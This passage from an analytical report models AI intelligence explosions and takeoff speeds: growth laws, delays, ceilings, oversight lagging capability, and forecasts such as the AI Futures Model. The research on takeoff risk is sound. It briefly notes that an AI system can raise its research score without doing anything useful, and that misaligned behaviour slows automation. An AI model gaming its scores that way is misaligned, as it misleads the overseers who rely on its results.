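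### Growth that outruns every exponential

Ord starts with continuous growth, in which the speed of progress depends only on the current level, so dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), with A running from its starting value to infinity

When f is always positive, A explodes if and only if this integral is finite. Under the usual law, where f is proportional to A^(1+ε), the integral is finite for every positive ε, so modellers who use this law tend to treat all superexponential growth as explosive.

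Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = k·A·log A

Here the integral is infinite, so A never explodes. The solution is log A(t) = log A₀ × e^(k·t), so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. A eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord finds the law plausible if A counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, for example because they learn a little from one another's work.

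The boundary is narrow, since replacing log A with (log A)² makes A explode. Researchers cannot determine by measurement which side of the boundary AI research is on, because the integral depends on f at every level up to infinity and they can only observe a finite range. Rising growth rates do not prove an explosion either. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite.

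### The time for one round of improvement

Ord calls the duration of one round of the feedback loop the generation time. If the nth round takes time Tₙ, an explosion requires that the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … be finite and that capability grow without bound as the rounds continue.

If every generation takes the same amount of time, only finitely many fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability cannot explode. Generation times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on still add up to infinity. An explosion requires them to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The capability gains can also shrink with each generation, as long as capability has no upper bound.

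Forecasters usually quote doubling times, which don't show whether this condition holds. Suppose every round takes six months, but the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by 16, and so on. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the generation time stays at six months and capability remains finite.

Two of Ord's examples show that the condition has little to do with how fast capability grows over practical periods. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds 1/n to A. If both start at A = 1, then after four rounds, or about two months, A is a 620-digit number in the first and about 3 in the second. Yet only the second explodes, after about 101 months.

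Ord cites a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which growth explodes because each round is shorter than the last. AI researchers run on the chips they design, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and chip speed becomes infinite after four years. But factories need time to produce each new chip, however quickly the researchers think.

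Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly.

The effect of a minimum round length depends on how soon research reaches it. In an invented example, each round doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before until rounds reach the minimum length.

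| Shortest possible round | Gain when acceleration ends | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | explodes after 60 months | 39 months | 53 months |
| 1 month | 131,000-fold | 39 months | 53 months |
| 4 months | 16-fold | 45 months | 85 months |

A one-month minimum removes the explosion but makes almost no difference to either date, while a four-month minimum changes the second date considerably. Once rounds stop getting shorter, growth in this example continues at a constant rate, much faster than the original one. Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar course, with acceleration, then fast exponential growth, then a plateau.

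### A fixed delay before improvements take effect

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the usual growth law. If a new method takes a time D to reach the automated workforce, research effort today depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software of today:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t−D))^λ

The substitution Z = A^β removes today's software from the right-hand side and leaves

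dZ/dt = C·Z(t−D)^r

where C is a constant and r is the returns ratio. During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on software that existed before the start, so Z can rise only by a finite amount. The same is then true of the next D months, and so on. Z therefore stays finite on every date, whatever the value of r.

When r is above 1, growth still accelerates. Li and colleagues prove that in the long run, log A is multiplied by r every D months, so log A grows exponentially, as in Ord's counterexample. If D is 3 months and r is 1.386, log A doubles every

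3 × ln 2/ln 1.386 ≈ 6.4 months

Growth takes a while to approach this long-run pace. The next table gives a numerical solution of the equation with the central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The initial growth rate is equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, and software had stayed at its starting level for the previous three months.

| Gain in efficiency | No delay | Three-month delay | Constant-rate growth |
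|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.9 months | 16 months | 15 months |
| 100-fold | 13.9 months | 26 months | 30 months |
| 1,000-fold | 15.5 months | 33 months | 45 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 16.6 months | 43 months | 90 months |
| infinite | 16.65 months | never | never |

The delay makes the first tenfold gain slower than under constant-rate growth, because the workforce stays the same size for three months while ideas get harder to find. Later tenfold gains come much faster, with the sixth taking less than three months, although log A still takes almost 11 months to double as A rises from the thousandfold to the millionfold level.

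The delay greatly affects the dates, but it does not make takeoff slow. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which can happen without anything becoming infinite. Progress can also be dangerous without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade, leaving society much less time to respond.

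The theorem assumes that every improvement takes time to start speeding up research. If some improvements sped it up immediately, they might still drive an explosion by themselves, unless they ran out, as Ord expects.

### Ceilings on capability

Even without delays, software cannot improve forever on a given set of chips. Ord lists possible limits, including the best program that could run on the hardware, the best that neural networks can do, and a lack of training data for some skills. An explosion might stop at any of these, well short of the limits of intelligence.

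A simple way to add a ceiling K is to multiply the growth law by (1 − A/K), which is close to 1 at first and falls to zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting efficiency and the other constants keep their central values, the ceiling delays the first tenfold gain by only about a day. Growth is then fastest at 28% of the ceiling, when efficiency doubles every three weeks. Beyond that point, further progress slows growth, which is equivalent to r falling below 1. Efficiency reaches half of the ceiling after 15.8 months and 90% after 16.9 months, close to when the model without a ceiling explodes.

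The explosion date can therefore still be useful as the approximate date of a large jump. However, the model without a ceiling is badly wrong about the size of that jump. Measurements of early growth provide almost no information about the size, because such a distant ceiling barely affects early growth.

Some measures can reach infinity without breaking any physical law. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, this time becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100%. The system might still be poor at other tasks. A modeller who finds an explosion in such a measure should check whether it also appears in a measure with a natural maximum.

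### Fixed computing power

Scarce chips could end the acceleration much earlier than a ceiling on software would. In the most restrictive case, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power for experiments.

Suppose the existing chips can support experiments for at most ten times the initial research effort. Efficiency rises tenfold in 9.9 months, as before. After that, better software adds researchers but not the chips they need for experiments, so effort stays constant and efficiency grows by a nearly constant amount each month. A hundredfold gain takes 34 months in total, compared with 14 months without the shortage, and a thousandfold gain takes about 23 years. If the supply of chips keeps growing, the percentage growth rate of efficiency eventually equals r times that of the chip supply.

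This example is deliberately severe. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues got a more optimistic result from a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

### Natural resources

Roodman notes that his model of world output leaves out the economy's physical dependence on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. Even the fixed natural resources in his four-input economy do not prevent an explosion, because nothing uses them up.

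Roodman therefore ran another simulation in which production damages the stock. Resources, R, start at 1 and regrow at 0.1% a year, but each unit of output, Y, destroys 0.01 units of them:

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

The other constants and starting values are those of the run that exploded around 1800. For a long time output is tiny and resources increase, so output approaches an explosion about 1,000 years earlier. But once yearly output exceeds a tenth of the stock, resources begin to shrink. As output takes off, resources plummet, and output falls to zero.

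This collapse is hard to predict from output, because output is proportional to R^0.1. If the other inputs stayed the same, losing 90% of the resources would reduce output by only 21%. The other inputs are in fact growing rapidly, so the economy can keep accelerating until very few resources are left.

Roodman hopes that the scenario is unrealistic, since people would respond to growing scarcity and his equations leave out that response. Still, it shows why adding a ceiling to a model that explodes can mislead. A ceiling makes growth level off, but a shortage caused by growth itself can end in a collapse.

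### Moving AI labour to other work

AI companies could also slow the feedback loop deliberately by moving part of the automated workforce from capabilities research to safety, oversight or useful applications. Li and colleagues show that diverting a constant share of the workforce delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Diverting a share θ multiplies the explosion time by (1 − θ)^(−λ). With λ = 1.40, diverting half of the workforce delays the explosion from 16.65 to 44 months.

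A share that rises with capability can change the growth law itself. Suppose the share remaining in capabilities research is (A/A₀)^(−γ), where A₀ is the starting level. Research effort then grows as A^(1−γ) rather than in proportion to A, and the scale effect falls from λ − β to λ(1 − γ) − β. This is positive, so that A explodes, only if

γ < 1 − 1/r

At the central values, the threshold is about 0.28. Growth is exponential at the threshold and slower than exponential above it. The table shows the effect on the time to a thousandfold gain.

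| Share diverted | Growth of efficiency | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | explodes after 16.65 months | 15.5 months |
| always 50% | explodes after 44 months | 41 months |
| 47% at a 10-fold gain, 85% at a 1,000-fold gain (γ at the threshold) | constant rate | 45 months |
| 68% at a 10-fold gain, 97% at a 1,000-fold gain (γ = 0.5) | slower than exponential | 13 years |

Capability reaches the thousandfold level only four months apart under the second and third policies, although one leads to an explosion soon afterwards and the other never does. The two policies are nearly equivalent for someone concerned about that level of capability.

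Preventing an explosion also doesn't guarantee that oversight will keep up. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the company diverts just enough labour from capabilities research to keep capability growing exponentially, but oversight research has weaker returns. If oversight starts at 1, it has grown only 140-fold by the time capability has grown 10,000-fold, even though 99% of the workforce is by then working outside capabilities research.

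### Where to stop the model

A smooth growth law can leave out delays and limits only while they have little effect on growth. A reasonable rule is to stop relying on the law once any one of them would change the growth rate by about a tenth. With a ceiling of the kind described above, this happens when growth has reached a tenth of the ceiling, so the modeller should use the lowest plausible ceiling.

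The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the doubling time. A short delay lengthens each doubling by about λ·ln 2 times the delay, which is almost exactly the delay itself when λ is 1.40. At that value, the smooth law is accurate to within about 10% while doublings take at least ten times as long as the delay. If doublings take 4.5 months and the delay is three months, the smooth law is unsuitable from the start, and the modeller should use the version with a delay.

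To check whether a forecast depends on the cut, the modeller can run the model twice, once with the growth rate held constant after the cut and once with the smooth law continuing. For example, a one-week delay puts the cut where efficiency doubles every ten weeks, after a 5.6-fold gain. The first run reaches a tenfold gain at 10.1 months and the second at 9.9, so the cut hardly matters for that forecast. The runs reach a thousandfold gain at 25 and 15.5 months, so that forecast depends heavily on what happens after the cut, and the modeller needs to represent the delay explicitly.

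In a model with random shocks, the modeller should use the same random numbers in both runs and compare the upper and lower quantiles as well as the median. Simulated histories that accelerate early reach the cut first, so the chance of a very fast takeoff can change while the median stays the same. Neither run allows growth to reverse. If resource depletion is plausible, the modeller needs a third run in which output can collapse.

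## Turning the model into a forecast of takeoff speed

A forecaster has to choose a start level and an end level before turning simulated paths into takeoff speeds. In Li and colleagues' jump model, with ε at 0.39 and improvements that double capability, the first 32-fold gain takes 14.1 months on average and the next takes only 3.6.

### From simulated paths to takeoff lengths

The classic definition of takeoff speed is the time from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, but Cotra objects that both terms are very hard to define precisely. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) instead measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them.

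Small differences in the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Once the levels are fixed, the calculation has five steps:

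1. Draw the uncertain constants, such as r, once for each path and keep them fixed along it.
2. Simulate the path with its random shocks.
3. Record when the path first reaches the start level and when it first reaches the end level, and subtract.
4. If a path does not reach the end level in the time allowed, mark it as unfinished and keep it in the total.
5. Sort the lengths with the unfinished paths last, and read off the quantiles. Report the share of unfinished paths next to them.

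An easy mistake in the first step is to draw a new r at every time step. High and low values then cancel out along each path, and the forecast loses most of the uncertainty about r.

The time allowed for takeoff should run from the moment a path reaches the start level. If every simulation instead stops in 2040, a path that reaches the start level in 2038 is counted only if its takeoff lasts less than two years, so the forecast makes takeoff look too fast. Paths that never reach the start level have no takeoff length, and the modeller should report their share separately.

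### A worked example

Suppose AI research is fully automated, each improvement doubles efficiency, and the average wait for the next improvement is 4.5 months. Each path has ten years to reach the end level, which is ten doublings away, a 1,024-fold gain.

The table compares three calculations. The first uses the smooth growth law with r = 1.386. The second keeps that r and adds random waits. The third keeps the random waits but draws r for each path from the earlier illustrative distribution, which has a median of 1.23 and a 26% probability that r is at or below 1.

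| Calculation | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Unfinished after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 15.5 months | 15.5 months | 15.5 months | none |
| Path noise only | 8 months | 17 months | 31 months | fewer than 1 in a billion |
| Path noise and uncertain r | 5 months | 24 months | 125 months | 5% |

Adding uncertainty about r changes the slow end of the forecast far more than the fast end. The 5% quantile falls by three months, but the 95% quantile quadruples to more than ten years. The median also rises, mainly because the distribution is centred on a lower r than 1.386. With r fixed at 1.23, path noise alone gives a median of about 23 months.

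In this model, every path eventually reaches any finite level, even when r is below 1, so unfinished paths are just slow. But if the end level is the explosion itself, the 26% of paths with r at or below 1 never reach it, and there is no 95% quantile. A modeller could still report the median, since more than half of the paths explode.

### How much time is left

In the jump model with equal improvements and known constants, uncertainty about the remaining time does not shrink relative to the average remaining time.

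According to Li and colleagues, this is because each improvement shortens all later waits by the same proportion. The rest of the path is therefore a faster copy of the whole path, with the same relative spread, regardless of how long ago the last improvement came.

If each improvement doubles capability and ε is 0.39, the remaining time averages 4.22 times the current doubling time, with 5% and 95% quantiles of 2.15 and 7.10 times. The current doubling time is the average wait for the next doubling at the present level, which can differ a lot from how long the last doubling took.

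| Current doubling time | Average time left | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 51 months | 26 months | 85 months |
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 months | 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |

The range narrows from 59 months to five, but the slow end is always 3.3 times the fast end.

The forecast date also keeps moving, even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Each day without an improvement moves the expected date one day later. When a doubling arrives, the expected date moves earlier by one doubling time. If the doubling time was 4.5 months, the expected time left drops immediately from 19.0 to 14.5 months. Repeated revisions in both directions are therefore poor evidence that a forecaster's model is wrong.

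Real forecasters don't know the constants, so they can still learn from new data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that another year of data should narrow its forecast on average. But the forecast could become less certain if progress turned out slower than expected, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### When a response has to start

The remaining-time result can also show when to begin preparing. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. The time left exceeds 2.148 doubling times with 95% probability, so it has to start while the doubling time is at least 12/2.148, or 5.6 months.

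In the worked example, the doubling time is 4.5 months and the chance of an explosion within the year is 14%, so the government is already too late to meet that standard. If it planned around the average time left, it would wait until the doubling time fell to 2.8 months, and would then fail to finish in time in 56% of cases.

The threshold depends on how large the improvements are. With 1% improvements, the government could wait until growth was equivalent to a doubling time of 3.5 months, while with 900% improvements it would have to start at a doubling time of 7.8 months.

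The explosion is also a late deadline for safeguards, because capability may become dangerous well before it. If the safeguards must be ready before a 1,024-fold gain, the threshold for doubling-sized improvements rises from 5.6 to 6.4 months. With r as uncertain as in the worked example, it rises to about 10 months, because some possible values of r imply much faster growth. Uncertainty about r is therefore a reason to start earlier, even though it also makes a very slow takeoff more likely.

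Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observable events should make them reassess their plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. A threshold for the doubling time could serve the same purpose and, unlike a calendar date, would adjust to the pace of progress. But the rule applies only once research is fully automated. The 4.5-month figure is for recent gains in training efficiency, so it doesn't mean the countdown in the example has begun.

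### Telling acceleration from steady growth

A government that waits for clear evidence of acceleration may use up the time it needs. The test described earlier, in which Li and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error either way, shows how much time this could take. The observer calculates how much more probable the recorded waits are under acceleration than under steady growth, then decides once between the two.

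The next table replaces the earlier approximate counts for ε = 0.39 with exact ones and adds the time left when the last improvement arrives.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until they have arrived | Average time left | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
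| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.85 to 2.8 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days | 2 to 19 days |

Large improvements require fewer observations, but each one covers much more of the takeoff. Capability has grown less than fourfold after 130 improvements of 1%, but 512-fold after nine doublings, by which time growth is about eleven times as fast as at the start.

The test favours the observer in several ways. For example, it assumes that the observer knows the initial rate of improvement. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know this rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For 1% improvements, the observer would need about 207 and would have 7.5 months left instead of ten.

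The observer also knows how strong the acceleration would be. If it could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough, because very weak acceleration looks almost exactly like steady growth. The acceleration also begins with the first observation. Real acceleration could start at any time, so a monitor would have to keep checking, and every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm.

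Real observers don't see individual improvements either. They see papers, experiments and new models, and perhaps a company's figures on how much work it delegates to AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that such figures are a poor guide, because people notice gains in individual productivity immediately but can recognize real progress only in retrospect. He notes that AI has written nearly all the code at many companies, while the benefits to software users remain unclear.

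Finally, the test allows only two explanations, steady growth or an explosion. As discussed earlier with METR's findings, a feedback loop too weak to explode can also speed up growth for a year or two. Correctly rejecting steady growth therefore does not show that an explosion is coming.

### The AI Futures forecasts

Working forecasts usually replace "capability" with milestones that people can recognise. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both the dates of such milestones and the speed of takeoff between them. Three of the project's milestones matter here:

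- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each run of the model randomly draws one set of parameter values, such as how quickly AI's research judgement improves, and then follows a smooth path without further shocks. The spread of dates therefore reflects uncertainty about the parameters and doesn't account for good or bad luck in research.

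The authors then adjust the results by judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, gave these dates for Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

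The three nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. All three assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so the dates don't account for any deliberate slowdown.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead adjusts the length of takeoff, from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, separately for each path. Because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, he first sets a random upper limit on each length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. An eight-year takeoff thus has a 25% chance of being shortened to two years and a 25% chance of being shortened to five. He then gives each path a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that must happen in sequence. These adjustments add randomness to the length of takeoff, but not to progress along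 each path.

The August version also simulates the training run of the leading AI model. A better algorithm helps only after a company has trained a model with it, so this change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The project's best-known account of takeoff, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, describes a single trajectory and gives no probability distribution over takeoff speeds. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months.

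### The November update

The forecasts changed sharply after METR assessed Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used that assessment to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They kept their model's parameter distributions and selected the simulated paths that matched this figure in November 2026. In those paths, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027.

Simpler methods mostly give later dates:

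| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, selected paths | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in software speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in automation levels at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Trend in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

There are two dates for research judgement, one calculated with parameter uncertainty and one without. The full model gives an earlier date than the trend methods, partly because they leave out the extra acceleration that further automation would bring.

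The February date deserves some caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. The new median therefore depends on paths that would have made up fewer than 400 of 10,000, in an extreme part of the original distribution where the modellers had least reason to check their assumptions. And since the paths contain no random shocks, a surprisingly fast year can only mean that the constants are different. If shocks could also speed up a path, they might explain part of the surprise, and the forecast should move less.

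The update gives some support to this concern. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the paths that matched November alone typically grew faster.

In their overall judgement, all the authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

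An earlier start does not by itself imply a shorter takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

To estimate the typical length of takeoff, the modeller has to subtract the first milestone's date from the second's within each path, then take the median. Subtracting one median date from another can give a different answer. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives the project's median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as July 2027. That is five months after the February date, but the typical takeoff could be longer or shorter. Suppose three paths reach the first milestone in months 0, 6 and 12, and the second in months 20, 7 and 13. The median dates are months 6 and 13, seven months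 apart, but the takeoffs last 20, 1 and 1 months, so the median takeoff is one month.

### How research judgement moves the date

The post by ronbodkin adapts the AI Futures Model to show how much a forecast can depend on one assumption. It splits a research advance into three stages. First, AI finds something that works in a small experiment. Some share of the gain then survives when researchers repeat the experiment at full scale (transfer). Finally, the better score has to reflect something of real value, such as a more useful model (validity).

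AI can practise predicting transfer because a large experiment soon shows whether the prediction was right. Validity is harder to learn because people may disagree about what is valuable, and an AI system can raise its score without doing anything useful.

In both versions of the calculation, judgement about transfer improves by three standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace. Only the rate for validity changes:

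| Improvement in judging validity, per year of progress at the 2025 pace | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

At the lower rate, the same improvement in judgement takes six times as much progress. The date moves by only 20 months because other gains keep speeding progress up. That is still nearly as large as the 5% to 95% range of about 22 months that path noise produces in the worked example. Neither date has a probability attached, so to turn the comparison into a distribution, a modeller would have to assign a probability to each rate and sample a rate for every path.

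There is little evidence for choosing between the rates. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret results when given the research problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human expert attempts with less than half the computing power. On this measure, the advantage of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final scores, however, performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no change in the trend.

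So the measured pace of improvement differs about fivefold depending on the scale, even for tasks with a clear score. The test also leaves out choosing which problems to work on, and it can't show whether a high score would be valuable elsewhere. It therefore provides more evidence about transfer than about validity, the assumption that changes the forecast date.

### Errors in reading the output

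Some mistakes can be detected from the results without inspecting the code. One is quoting a finite average wait when the true average is infinite, as it is when r is uncertain and the end level is the explosion. Any batch of simulated waits has a finite average, but the modeller can detect the problem because that average keeps rising as they add paths. In the smooth model with r above 1, it rises by about 20 months for every tenfold increase in the number of paths, while the median stays close to 17.3 months. Among 10,000 such paths, the longest wait typically exceeds 7,000 years and alone adds about nine months to the average.

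That median can mislead because it includes only the paths that explode. Counting the 26% that don't explode raises the median to 27.5 months, so leaving them out makes takeoff look ten months faster. If a chart of the chance of explosion by each date climbs to 100% even though the model allows r to be below 1, the chart also leaves out the paths that don't explode.

Another mistake is to treat the smooth curve's date as the median. For doubling-sized improvements with r at 1.386, the smooth curve explodes after 16.65 months, but the median of the random paths is 17.9 months, and 58% of them explode after the smooth date. Under the earlier convention that fixes the average time of the first doubling, the smooth date is instead later than the median, at 19.0 months. Forecasters who quote the smooth date should also give the share of paths that explode before it, which shows how far the date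 is from the middle of the distribution.

Counting the same uncertainty twice makes the range too wide. In Roodman's model of world output, the combined standard deviation of about ten years already includes uncertainty about the constants, which has a standard deviation of eight years on its own. Adding its variance again would raise the combined figure to almost 13 years. To catch this error, the modeller can run the simulation once with the constants fixed and once without shocks, and check that the two variances roughly add up to the variance of the full forecast. The modeller can also test the model on past data. If its 90% ranges contain nearly every past outcome, they are probably too wide.

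A forecast can also count bottlenecks twice. Halstead considered whether poor reasoning and misaligned behaviour might delay Automated Coder, but noted that these problems had already reduced the measured speed-up from AI. A forecaster who extrapolates that speed-up and then adds a delay for the same problems needs a reason to think those problems will get worse.
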